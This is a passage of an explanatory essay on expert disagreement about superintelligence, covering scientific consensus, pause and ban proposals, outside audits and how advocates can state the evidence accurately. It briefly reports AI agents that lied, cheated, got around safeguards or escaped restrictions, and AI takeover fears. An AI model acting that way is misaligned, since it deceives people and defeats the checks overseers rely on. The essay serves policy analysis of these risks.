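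The petition's "broad" scientific consensus could mean 70% or 90% support, and the choice matters even more when the consensus involves hundreds or thousands of people. If each expert has an independent 80% chance of recognising a safe route, about 80% of a large group will support it. A rule that requires 70% support would almost always approve the route, while one that requires 90% almost never would.

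### Whether scientists can agree in time

Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that science is slow on purpose. She compares it to a court, which excludes some good evidence so that people with different biases can trust the verdict. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and she estimates that scientists took about eighty more years to reach a consensus.

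Cotra, who is very worried about AI, mostly defends this slowness. She sympathises with critics who say that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, though she strongly disagrees with them about the risk. She thinks that if governments stopped expecting policy to rest on established science, the result would more likely be vaccine bans and other harmful policies than careful rules for AI.

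But she also thinks these standards have a serious chance of getting people killed, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. In one randomised trial, the AI tools of early 2025 seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to test the tools of late 2025, the experiment failed because some programmers dropped out or switched tasks rather than risk having to do their normal work without AI.

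Even so, Cotra thinks scientists may agree on enough in time to justify serious technical standards. People once argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them work unsupervised. Developers have since done all three, and the public has seen thousands of examples of agents that lied, cheated or got around safeguards. She doesn't expect the evidence to become nearly as strong as the evidence that smoking causes cancer. But AI's rapid progress also produces evidence quickly, which could help scientists reach consensus sooner.

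She hopes for agreement about risks, which is easier to reach than agreement on a route to safe superintelligence. Each time an agent escapes its restrictions, experts learn something about the danger. Evidence that a route is sufficient is harder to gather, because each new generation of AI systems makes tests on the previous one less relevant. Faster progress may therefore bring agreement that superintelligence is dangerous well before agreement on how to make it safe.

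If this is right, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. A government that waits for consensus before it restricts AI will probably act late, while one that bans superintelligence until there is consensus on safety will probably keep the ban for a long time. The British government has so far been closer to waiting. In December 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence and that the AI Security Institute's job was to build an evidence base, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A year later the institute was still "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but it warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

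### Other conclusions from the same disagreement

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence permanently. It wants the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that each can verify, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly and openly. This would also address Ball's fear of a monopoly, since no single project would be in charge.

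Company leaders have moved in the same direction. In September, Dario Amodei called for pacing AI development. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation that included audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

Miotti thinks that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That is true only if the extra time is useless. Suppose each year of research has a 5% chance of producing an adequate safety method. Three years would give a 14% chance of success, and 14 years a 51% chance. If no method can work, both chances are zero and Miotti is right. The case for a slowdown therefore assumes that such a method exists and that people can find it by 2040. A permanent ban doesn't depend on that assumption,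 but it has to hold for much longer.

**Support for several approaches at once.** *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an online essay replying to Tegmark's division of the field into two camps, argues that the camps' plans aren't really opposed. The first is to stop the race through international agreement, and the second is to make superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues. The writer is pessimistic about alignment, but thinks that even optimists should put more money into the first plan because it gets much less than the second. A commenter adds that people should prepare to some extent for every major possibility, whichever they think most likely.

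The same reasoning applies to technical routes, where disagreement is a good reason to diversify only if partial funding buys real progress. Suppose exactly one of five routes can work, experts can't tell which, and a funder has $1 billion. If the whole sum would give the right route a 90% chance of being finished, backing one route at random succeeds 18% of the time. If $200 million would give the right route a 60% chance, funding all five succeeds 60% of the time. But if $200 million would give it only a 10% chance, because the research needs the whole sum, funding all five is worse than backing one at random.

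The two plans can also conflict. Another commenter points out that a long pause gives international politics more time to go wrong, and that some people expect governments to accept a serious pause only after seeing a frightening demonstration of AI. Someone who expects governments to need such a demonstration has a reason to keep building, which would alarm a supporter of the first plan.

**Transparency and outside checks** help whichever route turns out to be right. Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can "check the AI company's homework". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* explains Burnham's proposal for an international agreement under which developers would report risks and incidents, and independent experts would check how developers manage them. Burnham also wants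 people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, but he leaves open how developers should make that possible.

Outside audits are the recommendation that best fits what experts are known to agree on, because specialists already strongly support them. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but can't certify that a superintelligence that passes them is safe, because there is no accepted standard for which tests would be enough.

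**No special restriction on superintelligence.** Some people reject the first premise. A software veteran replying to Miotti in the magazine Persuasion calls fears of an AI takeover a science-fiction trope. He argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity in which machines can overtake people, that self-improvement will level off as nearly all processes do, and that AI won't develop goals of its own. He adds that a ban might deprive humanity of the tools to stop pandemics, asteroids or climate change.

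The last point is important because it increases the downside of the ban in the fourth premise. The others are weaker. Self-improvement could level off far above human ability, and an AI doesn't need a single measurable intelligence to be better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning. He also says people can now read a chatbot's deliberations by clicking its "thinking" indicator, but OpenAI's statement about Astra suggests that this is becoming less reliable.

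Even this critic wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. He and Tegmark disagree about almost every part of the argument for a ban, but both would require developers to satisfy an outside body before releasing their most capable AI.

### What an advocate can accurately say

Campaigners sometimes claim more agreement than anyone has measured. In his debate with Ball, Tegmark said that "most scientists who work on this agree that we have no clue" how to control something so much smarter than people. He may be right, but no one has surveyed scientists on that question. The closest evidence, from AE Studio's survey, is about the pace of research.

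Sobel's statement to Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control" is defensible, because even optimists like Garriga-Alonso can't yet show that current strategies will work. But he was careless when he wrote in PoliticsHome that "nobody will control it once it exists" if developers use anything like today's methods, because some specialists reject that prediction.

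| Claim | Problem | More accurate version |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts agree that superintelligence can't be controlled." | Yampolskiy argues this, but many specialists are working on methods they hope will succeed. | "Nobody has shown that they could control a superintelligence." |
| "Experts want a ban." | The petition lists only supporters, and most researchers in the AAAI survey opposed halting AGI research until it could be controlled. | "Leading AI researchers, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell, have called for a ban until there is scientific consensus and public support." |
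| "Experts say AI will probably kill everyone." | Most surveyed researchers give a much lower probability. | "In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%." |
| "Experts agree that the only safe option is not to build it." | This presents a point of logic as a technical finding. | "A superintelligence that nobody builds can't cause harm, and experts haven't agreed on a way to build one safely." |
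| "Experts can't agree, so there is no case for new rules." | They disagree about routes, but much less about precautions. | "In a 2023 survey of specialists, 98% supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous abilities and outside audits." |

An advocate for a ban who wants something shorter could say, "There is no sign that experts agree on any method for making superintelligence safe. Some of the people trying to build it say they don't have one. I don't think anyone should build it until that changes." The first two sentences describe the evidence, and the third is the advocate's own view. The advocate should expect to be asked how a ban would be enforced and what would end it.
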